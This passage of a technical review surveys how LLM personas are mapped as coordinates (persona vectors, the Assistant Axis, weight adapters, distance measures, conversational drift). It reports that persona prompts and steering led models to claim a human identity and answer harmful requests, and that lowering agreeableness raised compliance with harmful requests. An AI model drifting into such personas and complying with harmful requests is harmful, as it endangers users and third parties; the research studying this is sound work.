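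In the following tests, steering had small, predictable side effects on behaviour, milder than the angles suggest. Steering towards nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. When Feng and colleagues added the inventive and nervous vectors, carelessness rose from 2.8 to 11.2, exactly the sum of the two separate effects. When they held the outgoing direction fixed and varied compassion from −1 to 2, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion moved by only about two points.

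Overlap causes more trouble when someone uses the directions as coordinates. Let c be the cosine between two directions of length 1, and suppose a persona contains an amount a of the first and b of the second. Its reading on the first is then a + cb, and on the second b + ca. A persona with one unit of calm and no added dependability still gets a reading of 0.75 for dependability. Solving the two equations recovers the amounts:

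a = (first reading − c × second reading)/(1 − c²)

The more two axes overlap, the less accurately we can estimate how much of each trait a persona has. For calm and dependable, 1 − c² is 0.44, so an error of 0.1 in the calm reading becomes an error of 0.23 in the estimated amount of calm.

Another remedy is to adjust the directions until they are perpendicular, which *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) tries with Big Five directions from Llama and Mistral models. This makes the readings easier to combine but changes what they measure. Removing what "calm" shares with "dependable" discards 56 percent of the "calm" direction's squared length. The remainder is the part of calmness unrelated to dependability, which is not quite what most people mean by calm. *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* instead finds each new trait's direction after applying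 the earlier ones, so that the new direction fits the activations it will be applied to.

Combining trait vectors at high strength can fail regardless of the angles between them. Zeng and colleagues combined all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3, with both vectors at the highest strength they used. In some pairs of steerable traits, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than they had alone. This did not happen in any pair that included one of the model's default traits.

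### Axes from hundreds of roles

A list of traits can produce only the axes that someone thought to put on it. Lu and colleagues derived theirs from 275 roles instead, following the same steps for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They drew up the roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. The list includes ordinary people such as a gamer, and beings such as an oracle and a hive.
2. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role, and the researchers used the same 240 questions for every role. One asks how the character views people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions give 1,200 responses per role, or 330,000 per model.
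3. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each response played the role fully, played it somewhat while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it.
4. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations of the full responses and of the partial ones separately, and kept an average if it had at least ten responses behind it. "Robot" could therefore supply two vectors, one for a full robot and one for an AI with robotic traits. This left 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.
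5. They subtracted the mean of all the vectors and calculated the principal components.

Four components account for 70 percent of the variation between the vectors in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. A three-dimensional plot therefore leaves out much more of Llama's variation than of Gemma's. Each vector contains thousands of numbers, so even 19 components are a large reduction.

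The 70 percent figure is for averages of up to 1,200 responses, and averaging removes most of what is peculiar to any one response, including its topic. Lu and colleagues also projected 18,777 responses from ordinary chats onto the components, which explained only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variation in activations, depending on the model. They suggest that much of the rest concerns content and grammar, which is plausible, since a recipe request and a tax question should produce different activations whichever character answers them. A position based on a single reply is therefore much less reliable than one based on hundreds.

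Gemma's 448 vectors come from 275 roles, so at least 173 roles appear twice, once as a full performance and once as an AI with some of the role's traits. This builds many differences between "in character" and "still an AI assistant" into the data, which may partly explain why the first component tracks how closely a role resembles the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues have some evidence that the axis does not depend on this. When they repeated the procedure with 240 traits in place of roles, the first component ran from traits such as flippant and bitter to traits people would expect of an assistant, such as conscientious and calm. Recalculating the role components with one vector per role would be a stronger test.

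### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues next located the default persona among the roles. They collected another 1,200 responses, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", and projected the average onto the components. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the default persona was near the extreme of the first component, 0.03 from the end. It was closer to the middle on the next nine, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

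This led them to define an Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default persona − average of all fully played roles

The formula has the same form as a persona vector, with "being the Assistant" as the trait. The cosine between this axis and the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, which puts them less than about 45 degrees apart. They are far closer than expected by chance, but not interchangeable. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models, because the roles in those models may differ most in something other than how much they resemble the Assistant.

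Steering a model's activations along the axis changes its behaviour. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles that models usually play while calling themselves an AI, such as economist and debugger, and steered the activations away from the Assistant end. Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it described being born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to invent names for nonhuman characters. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. Researchers can also use the axis to track whether a persona drifts during a conversation.

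The axis seems to come largely from pretraining, before models are trained to be assistants. Lu and colleagues ran Gemma's responses through the base version of Gemma, which has not had that later training, and repeated the calculation. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the trained model had written the text that the base model was reading. It shows that the base model represents the differences between the roles when it reads them, but not that it would play them in the same way.

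When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the completions more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. Anthropic suggests that the Assistant may have inherited some of its character from these human roles.

The method has limits that more data would not remove. The axes depend on which roles Claude proposed and how well each model could play them. The axes are also straight lines, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a persona may involve information that no straight line captures, or that is stored in the weights without appearing in the activations.

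### Coordinates in the weights

Researchers can also use a model's weights to describe a character. Suppose a researcher trains a copy of a model to be agreeable and then subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The differences form a vector. Adding half of this vector to the original weights should make the model somewhat more agreeable, and subtracting it should make the model less agreeable.

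In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait, using 10,000 example dialogues per copy. They subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights and added the differences back at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0. For single traits, the strength had a correlation above 0.9 with the resulting trait score, which a language model assigned from interview-style answers. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale.

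Mixtures of all five traits worked less well. The average correlation fell to between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on how Sun and colleagues combined the changes, compared with 0.83 for prompts that listed adjectives. Part of the reason may be that each trait was applied weakly. The model followed instructions less well when the five strengths summed to more than 2, so each was limited to 0.4.

A full set of changes to a model's weights has one number for each weight. Low-rank adapters, or LoRAs, need far fewer. The weights are arranged in large tables called matrices, and a LoRA adds to each one the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-1 adapter for it needs one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, or 8,192 in total, and a rank-64 adapter needs 64 times as many. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*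 (2026) trains behaviours into a model with 1.5 billion weights using even fewer numbers. It learns one for each activation at each layer, about 40,000 in total, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA.

Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this approach in *Persona Cartography*. They treated a persona as a position in a space of Big Five traits and used LoRA adapters to move models within that space. They trained ten adapters for each of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, one to strengthen and one to weaken each trait.

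Training began with a short first-person statement, for example that the model is high in extraversion, not low, and does not vary on the other four traits. A teacher model wrote pairs of answers, one that fitted the statement and one that did not, and training made the fitting answers more likely. The model then trained on its own reflections about its character and on conversations with itself. This second stage is meant to make the model describe itself as extraverted as well as act that way.

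Baines and colleagues checked these two effects separately. They used a multiple-choice test to measure how the model described itself. Language-model judges, calibrated against human-validated ratings, scored its ordinary writing on each trait from −4 to 4. The judges' scores are more useful because self-descriptions predict behaviour poorly. The full set of tests covered only Llama 3.1 8B, and the results for most of the other models come from multiple-choice questions.

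Every adapter changed its target trait more than the other four. Its effect grew fairly steadily with its strength, and reversing the sign of a strengthening adapter had much the same effect as the weakening one. When Baines and colleagues combined the adapters for low conscientiousness and high extraversion, each trait's score was close to what its adapter had produced alone, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. The trait changes remained after the researchers cut the adapters from rank 64 to rank 1, so a fairly simple change to the weights can shift a trait.

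Some of the side effects are useful. Gemma 3 27B tends to become frustrated and desperate over several turns when it can't solve a problem, and an adapter for low neuroticism reduced this. Lowering agreeableness in Llama made it comply with more harmful requests, possibly because the training defined agreeableness to include concern for others as well as compliance. Combining five adapters started to damage Llama's general knowledge when their strengths summed to more than about 2, which is also the limit Sun and colleagues found for instruction-following in that model. Larger models lost less of their general knowledge.

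Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter with the same procedure but with an instruction not to vary on any trait, so it should have left the persona unchanged. Instead, it changed how often Llama apologised for mistakes it had not made, by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. Some of what looks like a trait effect may therefore come from the training procedure. Comparing each adapter with the control, instead of with the original model, would measure the trait more fairly.

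### A map of the adapters

The adapters can also serve as points in a space. Baines and colleagues joined all of an adapter's changes into one vector, with the original model at zero. Each strengthening adapter had a negative cosine with its weakening counterpart. The two adapters for a trait also fell on opposite sides of the original model on the first four principal components of the ten adapters and the original.

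The tenth and last component separated the original model from all ten adapters, which suggests that the training changed something regardless of the trait. Baines and colleagues tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this component, but this removed the traits too. The shared change and the traits are evidently less separate in the weights than they look on the plot.

*Fine-Tuned Multi-Agent Framework for Detecting OCEAN in Life Narratives* (2026) shows a similar map for a system that judges personality from life stories. Adapters for different traits are well separated on two principal components, and even adapters for different levels of one trait are distinct. But two training runs on the same trait would also end at different points, so without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the distance between two adapters is due to personality rather than chance. Baines and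 colleagues say their own map also needs more runs, as well as more traits.

They also looked for traits that are not on any human list. They generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns with Llama, asked it 72 either-or questions after each one, and ran a factor analysis on the answers. They named the four resulting factors tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They then trained one adapter to strengthen initiative and another to weaken it. The strengthening adapter worked, the weakening one was less effective, and both reduced caution. This procedure combines axes derived from data with changes to the weights, but the axes come from a questionnaire, so the usual doubts about self-descriptions apply.

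### What each method requires

| Method | Access to the model | Starting list | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | Read activations; change them to steer | Traits | At least 200 responses per trait |
| Role components | Read activations | Hundreds of roles | About 330,000 responses per model, each graded |
| Adapters | Train weights | Traits and a definition of each | One training run per direction |

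Persona vectors take the least work if a researcher already knows which traits matter. Finding a direction takes five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which gives the 200 responses in the table if the model answers each combination once. Thorough testing takes longer. Zeng and colleagues report that a full search over layers and strengths takes around 10 hours on a graphics processor for each trait, so 53 traits would take about 530 hours per model. Role components require far more text initially, but they can reveal a difference that nobody thought to look for. A researcher can then measure that difference with little work by subtraction, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis.

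Asking a model to play a pirate changes its activations but not its weights. Weight coordinates therefore can't track a persona through a conversation, but they can show how training has changed a model before it writes anything. For a developer who wants a lasting change of character, an adapter is also more practical than steering activations, since it needs no intervention while the model writes.

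Outsiders studying a commercial model can't use any of these methods. They can have judges score its writing on the Big Five, as Baines and colleagues did, and use the five scores as coordinates. They can change those coordinates only by prompting the model.

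## Measuring how far apart two characters are

The distance between two personas' coordinates can measure how different the personas are. Shigemura lists this as the first advantage of coordinates over types. But distance can also be measured between types, and there are several ways to calculate distance from coordinates, which can give different results for which of two personas is closer to a third.

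### Counting letters

The distance between two MBTI types is the number of letters that differ, from 0 to 4. In Pan and Zeng's tests, ChatGPT was typed as an ENTJ and GPT-4 as an INTJ, so they are one letter apart. Counting letters doesn't require choosing a scale, and anyone can check the result. But the measure is coarse, because it sorts the 15 other types into only four groups by their distance from a given type, with four types at one letter, six at two, four at three and one at four.

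Counting differing letters can also misrank personas by how far apart they are. Pan and Zeng's scores allow a comparison if each scale's score is converted to a share, such as ChatGPT's 12 extraverted answers out of 21. The distance between two models is then the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their shares on the four scales.

| Pair | Types | Letters that differ | Distance between scores |
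|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | ENTJ, INTJ | 1 | 0.36 |
| Bloom 7B and BaiChuan 13B | ISTJ, INFP | 3 | 0.13 |

Bloom and BaiChuan have similar scores, but the scores fall on opposite sides of three cutoffs, so their types differ in three letters. ChatGPT and GPT-4 differ in only one letter, although their scores are almost three times as far apart.

A distance of 0 also doesn't mean that two personas are the same. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), language-model agents took an MBTI test after 100 steps of a simulated community, and agents of the same type answered differently. The paper concludes that every agent had acquired its own personality. That conclusion is too strong, because Tosato and colleagues found that reordering the questions alone changes a model's answers.

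### Euclidean distance

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points, as a ruler would measure it:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

Here x₁ and y₁ are the two personas' positions on the first axis, and so on. A difference of 0.1 counts equally on every axis, so the result depends on the scale chosen for each axis.

Shigemura's three-dimensional Emotional Vector Space shows how much this matters. It places texts by countable features such as vocabulary variety, logical connectives and second-person pronouns. Two of its axes run from 0 to 1, but Logic–Emotion runs from −1 (emotion) to +1 (logic). Shigemura gives these centroids, or average positions, for the three groups of personas.

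| Group | Silence–Chaos | Logic–Emotion | Loneliness–Resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.42 | +0.12 | 0.58 |
| Resonator | 0.73 | −0.38 | 0.81 |
| Constructor | 0.31 | +0.54 | 0.33 |

Resonator and Constructor differ by 0.42, 0.92 and 0.48 on the three axes. The squared differences (0.18, 0.85 and 0.23) sum to about 1.25, so the Euclidean distance between the two is about 1.12. Shigemura's paper gives 0.98, which doesn't match the distance calculated from its centroids. About two thirds of the squared distance comes from Logic–Emotion, which has twice the range of the other axes. Halving the values on that axis would give all three the same range.

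| Pair | Printed distance | Recalculated | With Logic–Emotion halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer and Resonator | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Observer and Constructor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Resonator and Constructor | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.79 |

The three pairs stay in the same order, but Logic–Emotion no longer contributes most to the largest distance. It now accounts for 34 percent of the squared distance between Resonator and Constructor, slightly less than Loneliness–Resonance at 37 percent. Shigemura's finding that Logic–Emotion separates these groups most therefore depends on the range of the axis. Shigemura also offers a weighted distance that multiplies the squared differences by 1.0, 1.5 and 1.2. Logic–Emotion gets the largest weight, which raises its share to 74 percent.

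The right scaling depends on whether readers find a step of 0.1 towards logic as noticeable as a step of 0.1 towards chaos, which arithmetic can't show. Shigemura says that the chosen ranges make distances perceptually meaningful, but leaves evaluation by human readers to future work.

Euclidean distance also tends to grow with the number of axes. *SAC* (2025) compared models on the 16 traits of the 16PF questionnaire. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 1.50 apart, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 2.33 apart. Dividing by √16 turns these distances into typical differences per trait of about 0.38 and 0.58 points. Without that step, comparing them with distances based on five traits would be misleading.

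### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows drawn from zero to the two personas and ignores how long the arrows are:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (length of x × length of y)

Subtracting the cosine similarity from 1 gives a distance. Two personas that differ from zero in the same direction have a cosine distance of 0, even if one differs mildly and the other strongly. This makes the measure useful for comparing kinds of character regardless of intensity. Lu and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the roles and traits most like the default assistant.

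*Clinical subtyping using community detection* illustrates a similar choice with test scores. Ali scores 95 on verbal ability, Bobby 90 and Charu 140. Ali is closer to Bobby by distance. But if Ali and Charu both do best on verbal ability and Bobby does best on motor tasks, a measure that compares profiles pairs Ali with Charu. The paper compares profiles using correlation, which equals cosine similarity after subtracting each person's own average score.

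Euclidean distance and cosine similarity also give conflicting results in the Emotional Vector Space. Observer is closer to Constructor (0.50) than to Resonator (0.63) by Euclidean distance, but closer to Resonator (0.87) than to Constructor (0.76) by cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity depends on where zero is. In Shigemura's space, zero means no chaos, no resonance and an even balance of logic and emotion, which isn't a typical persona. If we measure from the average of the three centroids instead, Observer has a cosine of 0.57 with Constructor and −0.65 with Resonator, so the order reverses again. Observer is so close to that average that a small change in its coordinates can change its direction a lot, which is another reason not to rely on cosine for personas near zero.

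Cosine similarity ignores vector length but still depends on the scale of each axis. Halving the Logic–Emotion axis raises the cosine between Resonator and Constructor from 0.35 to 0.76. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove a more general version of this problem, in which some linear models do not determine a unique set of cosine similarities between the embeddings they learn, so the values can be arbitrary.

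In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few dimensions with large values can dominate the cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. When variation was spread evenly across dimensions, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. When a few dimensions accounted for much of the variation, measures that limit the influence of large values did better. Their rankings of sentence pairs correlated more strongly with the correct rankings, by 0.055 on average and by 0.067 for Qwen2.5 7B. Removing the dominant directions nearly eliminated this advantage. These tests used sentences rather than personas, but Qwen2.5 7B is the base version of a model that Feng and colleagues steered, so persona researchers have reason to check for the same problem.

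A variant of cosine distance also ignores the sign. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) compares persona vectors by 1 − |cos|, which gives exactly opposite vectors a distance of 0. The paper uses this to see how many different directions a set of vectors covers, so "calm" and "nervous" can count as one. But it would be badly wrong as a measure of how alike two characters are.

### Mahalanobis distance

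Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a difference is, given how much personas normally vary. If the axes vary independently, the calculation is simple. Divide each difference by the standard deviation on that axis, then proceed as for Euclidean distance. The general formula also allows for axes that vary together:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)]

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the personas vary on each axis and how much each pair of axes varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, makes a difference between two characters count for less in directions where the personas vary more.

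In the earlier example of four personas, exclamation marks and emotion words mostly rose together, so the personas varied most along the diagonal. The teenager and the accountant are at opposite ends of that diagonal, and the Euclidean distance between them is 5.7. The sports commentator and the poet are on opposite sides of it, 2.8 apart. The standard deviation is 2 along the diagonal and 1 across it, so both pairs have a Mahalanobis distance of 2.8.

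*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simpler form, which rescales each axis separately. In its ten-dimensional space, a terse emergency nurse and an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate are 22.5 apart before rescaling and 7.2 after. The second figure is easier to interpret because a typical pair among the paper's 30 personas is about 3 apart after rescaling.

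This method requires choosing which group's variation counts as normal, instead of choosing a scale. Shigemura gives each group its own covariance matrix. The Resonator and Constructor centroids are 5.9 apart under the Resonators' matrix and 16.1 apart under the Constructors' matrix. Among Resonators, calmer texts also tend to be more logical and less engaged with the reader, so moving towards Constructor follows the group's existing pattern. Among Constructors, calmer texts tend to be less logical, so a Resonator, which is both more chaotic and more emotional, goes against that group's pattern. Averaging the two matrices gives a distance of 6.8.

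Shigemura treats a text as typical of a group if it lies within 2.0 of the group's centroid. If a group's texts follow a normal distribution, about 26 percent of them fall outside this limit in three dimensions, compared with 5 percent in one.

### Geodesic distance

The geodesic distance between two personas is the length of the shortest path between them that passes only through points corresponding to personas. Two villages on opposite shores of a lake may be one kilometre apart in a straight line but five by road. Likewise, if some mixtures of activations correspond to no coherent character, a straight line between two personas could pass through those mixtures.

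Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, argue that personas lie on a manifold, a possibly curved surface inside the much larger space of activations. They point out that trait directions overlap, that some traits resist steering and that combinations of traits can behave unexpectedly. These findings are weak evidence of curvature. Directions can overlap in a flat space too, and a trait score already near 100 can't rise much whether the space is flat or curved.

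To estimate geodesic distance, Xu and colleagues link each persona to its nearest neighbours, give each link a cost and find the cheapest chain of links:

d(x, y) = minimum, over all chains from x to y, of the sum of the link costs

The cost of a link is close to a Mahalanobis distance, except that the covariance matrix comes only from nearby personas. Xu and colleagues calculate it from both ends of the link and take the average. The result depends on which personas are in the sample and how many neighbours each may have, and an unsampled region looks the same as one where no persona can exist.

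Xu and colleagues tested the procedure on shapes whose true distances they knew. With 5,000 points on a rolled-up sheet, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true distances. The correlation fell to 0.86 when the sheet was in a ten-dimensional space. Their persona data has fewer points and many more dimensions, so they expect the estimates to be less accurate for that data.

### Which distance predicts behaviour?

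For their main experiment, Xu and colleagues collected about 2,000 personas, roughly 1,500 from a general collection and 500 from literature. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B answer 40 questions as each persona, such as what they would do after finding an envelope with $500 in an empty hotel hallway. They recorded the activations at the end of each answer, subtracted the activations the model had when answering without a persona, and averaged the differences over the 40 questions.

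They then estimated how many dimensions the personas occupy. A thread in a room is one-dimensional, even though the room has three dimensions, because you can only move along its length. Two methods of counting such directions gave 20 to 23 dimensions for Llama, 17 to 20 for Qwen and 15 to 17 for Mistral. These figures suggest that three or five coordinates leave out a lot. But they are not counts of personality traits, because the personas also differ in profession, background and the subjects they bring up.

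Xu and colleagues then measured behaviour separately, using 48 multiple-choice and 102 open-ended questions on subjects such as moral values, risk and ways of making decisions. To calculate the behavioural distance between two personas, they gave one third of the weight to the multiple-choice answers and two thirds to the embeddings of the open-ended answers. From these distances they built 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, a second persona from the 5 percent that behaved most like the anchor, and a third from the 20 percent that behaved least like it. The third also had to be at least three times as far from the anchor as the second.

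A distance between activations orders a triplet correctly if it puts the second persona closer to the anchor than the third is. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time.

| Distance | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Euclidean | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Shortest route with Euclidean steps | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
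| Geodesic | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

All of these distances carry some information about behaviour, and their ranking is the same in all three models. The gain doesn't come only from comparing embeddings with activations. On the multiple-choice questions alone, geodesic distance scored 65.2 percent for Llama, compared with 60.2 percent for Euclidean distance.

Even so, these results are weak for such an easy test. The triplets contrast personas that behave very alike with personas that behave very differently, and Euclidean distance still gets 38 percent wrong. Unreliable labels probably don't explain most of these errors, because psychology students who read ten answers from each persona in 200 of the triplets agreed with the automatic ordering 86.1 percent of the time.

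The relationship is weak, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the distances from any one persona to the others, in activations and in behaviour, follow a joint normal distribution. Two candidates picked from the nearest 5 percent and the farthest 20 percent then differ by about 3.5 standard deviations in behavioural distance. With a gap that large, a correlation of only 0.13 is enough for 62.1 percent accuracy, and 0.19 is enough for 68.2 percent. At those correlations, a researcher comparing two randomly chosen personas would order them correctly about 54 and 56 percent of the time, respectively.

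The extra accuracy of geodesic distance comes from rescaling and from following a route, which contribute almost independently. For Llama, rescaling alone improves on Euclidean distance by 2.2 points, following a route alone by 3.7, and both together by 6.1.

Xu and colleagues also sorted pairs of personas by the ratio of geodesic to Euclidean distance. For the quarter of pairs with the lowest ratios, switching to geodesic distance raised Llama's accuracy only from 63.8 to 65.2 percent. For the quarter with the highest ratios, it raised accuracy from 58.9 to 70.6 percent. They attribute the larger gain to curvature. But a high ratio can also mean that two personas differ in a rare direction, because geodesic distance, unlike Euclidean distance, rescales each step.

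A separate measure, curvature, compares the neighbours of two linked personas. It is positive if the neighbours are closer together than the personas themselves, and negative if they are farther apart. Professional personas such as teachers and doctors tended towards positive curvature, and fictional characters towards negative. Curvature had a correlation of only 0.08 with how densely the sample covered each region, so uneven sampling probably doesn't explain the pattern.

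Xu and colleagues compared seven distances, none of them based on type labels or Big Five scores. Nobody appears to have tested whether the number of differing MBTI letters predicts how differently two personas behave. The triplets would make this easy to check, by assigning each persona a type and counting the letters that differ. Letter counts would be at a disadvantage because they often tie. If the four letters were independent, evenly split and unrelated to behaviour, the two candidates would be equally far from the anchor in 27 percent of triplets. But a distance based on activations succeeds so modestly that letter counts might not do much worse. Until someone runs the comparison, the claim that coordinates measure similarity better than types rests mainly on the finer detail that coordinates provide.

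Sun, Lu and colleagues provide another reason to test distances against behaviour. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier words and uses them to write each new one. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write as the terse nurse but replaced some of these stored results with ones from the anxious bootcamp graduate. They then compared the stored results with those from each persona's own run. In the changed layers, cosine similarity was higher to the graduate than to the nurse, by 0.91 when they replaced early layers and by 0.89 when they replaced middle ones. But only the middle-layer change made the nurse sound like the graduate, with 15.5 words or phrases typical of the graduate, such as "um", per hundred words. The early-layer change produced almost none.

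The similarity was bound to be high in the layers the researchers had overwritten, and the experiment covered only one pair of personas, with ten short samples for each change. The experiment still shows that two personas can be close in one part of a model but behave quite differently.

### The route between two personas

If the distance between two personas is meaningful, a point halfway between them should be a believable intermediate character. Xu and colleagues steered the models to ten points between each of 200 pairs of personas, both along a straight line and along the geodesic. They measured coherence as the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of responses written at the same point. For the 50 pairs with the highest ratios of geodesic to Euclidean distance, coherence changed as follows.

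| Point on the route | Straight line | Geodesic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| One quarter | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Halfway | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Three quarters | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| End | 0.72 | 0.72 |

One pair was a paediatrician who avoids conflict and a combative trial lawyer, both responding to public criticism from a colleague. The persona halfway along the straight line welcomed the criticism and strongly disagreed with it in the same reply. The persona halfway along the geodesic calmly accepted the valid points and asked for a later meeting to present its evidence. Human raters also found the geodesic personas more natural in these high-ratio pairs, scoring them 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for the straight-line personas. In low-ratio pairs, the scores were 3.72 and 3.65.

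Part of the geodesic's advantage may come from staying close to personas in the sample. The point between the paediatrician and the lawyer may be coherent because it resembles a third character, such as a tactful manager, rather than because it mixes the two evenly. But Big Five scores give some evidence that the geodesic leads in the right direction. For Llama's high-ratio pairs, 69 percent of the trait changes along the geodesic were towards the target persona, compared with 52 percent along the straight line.

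## Following a character as it changes

A persona's trajectory has a direction and a speed, so an observer may see the persona moving toward the border between two types before its label changes.

### Measuring a path

Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be a persona's positions at successive replies. Four measures describe the path.

- Step length is the distance between one position and the next, |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|. It is the persona's speed.
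- Path length is the sum of all the steps.
- Net displacement is the distance from the first position to the last, |xₙ − x₀|.
- Return rate, α, describes recovery from a disturbance. If a persona starts a distance d₀ from its usual position and is d₀e^(−αt) away after t replies, the distance halves every 0.69/α replies.

*SPASM* (2026) uses a related measure. It asks a persona the same questions before and during a conversation, measures the cosine distance between the embeddings of each later answer and the original, and calculates the area under the curve of these distances over the conversation. A persona whose answers change briefly has a smaller area than one whose answers change just as much and stay changed.

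Shigemura illustrates a trajectory with four consecutive texts by one persona. In the first, the persona describes a quiet street in plain sentences, and in the second it asks what stirs beneath the silence. The third breaks into fragments such as "HeardheardHEARD", and the fourth is calm again. The last column below gives the group whose centroid is nearest to each text.

| Stage | Position | Step length | Nearest group |
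|---|---|---|---|
| Static | (0.2, +0.1, 0.3) | – | Observer |
| Resonance | (0.5, −0.2, 0.5) | 0.47 | Observer |
| Collapse | (0.9, −0.6, 0.7) | 0.60 | Resonator |
| Return to static | (0.3, 0.0, 0.4) | 0.90 | Observer |

The path length is 1.97 but the net displacement is only 0.17, so comparing the first text with the last would miss nearly all the movement. The labels show the collapse only once it has happened. The coordinates signal it one text earlier, because the first step cuts the distance to the Resonator centroid from 0.88 to 0.43 while the label is still Observer.

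Shigemura calls this sequence representative, but it doesn't fit the paper's other figures. The largest drift the paper lists between consecutive cycles is 0.158, a third of the shortest step in this sequence. The recovery is also too fast. The persona's distance from the Observer centroid falls from 0.87 to 0.25 in one cycle, but at the return rate given for Observers, 0.18 per cycle, it would fall only to 0.73. The return rates are doubtful too, because they imply half-lives of 3.2 to 5.8 cycles and Shigemura's records follow each persona for only three to five.

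Shigemura's equation of motion has a sign error. Leaving out two other terms, it is:

dx/dt = −∇V(x), where V(x) = Σ A exp(−|x − C|²/2σ²)

The sum runs over the three centroids C. V is like the height of a landscape, and the minus sign before ∇V makes the persona roll downhill. Each term in the sum is largest at its centroid, so the centroids are hilltops and personas roll away from them, although Shigemura describes them as the bottoms of wells with depth A. A minus sign in front of the sum would correct this. One of the omitted terms pulls the persona back towards its current centroid, so the printed equation can still return the persona there, but only if that pull is stronger than the push from V.

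### Drift away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues provide much better evidence that coordinates can track a changing character. They measured movement along the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average role to the default persona, in simulated conversations with Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions of AI. For each subject, the researchers invented five users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns playing the users, in case one model's habits affected the result.

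All three models stayed close to their default persona when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept a model near the Assistant end. A model moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed it to describe its own experience or asked it to write in a particular voice.

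Much of this movement seems to follow the user's latest message. An embedding of that message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the position of the next reply. It predicted only 10 percent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. This lower figure is not very surprising, because the change also depends on where the persona was before. The persona may therefore have little tendency to keep moving in one direction without prompting, and a steady drift may reflect a conversation that is becoming more emotional or more searching. But each message also responds to what the model has just written, so the regression can't fully separate the user's influence from the model's.

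One of the case studies fits this reading. A user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and Qwen's position dropped at once. It rose again as the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. When the user later asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. If recovery depends on what the user asks, a single return rate like Shigemura's can't describe it.

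Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position predicts harmful replies. They combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. Position after the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies, explaining 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Replies near the Assistant end rarely led to harmful ones, but distance alone did not make a persona dangerous. A demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

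The researchers also limited the movement directly, with a method they call activation capping:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

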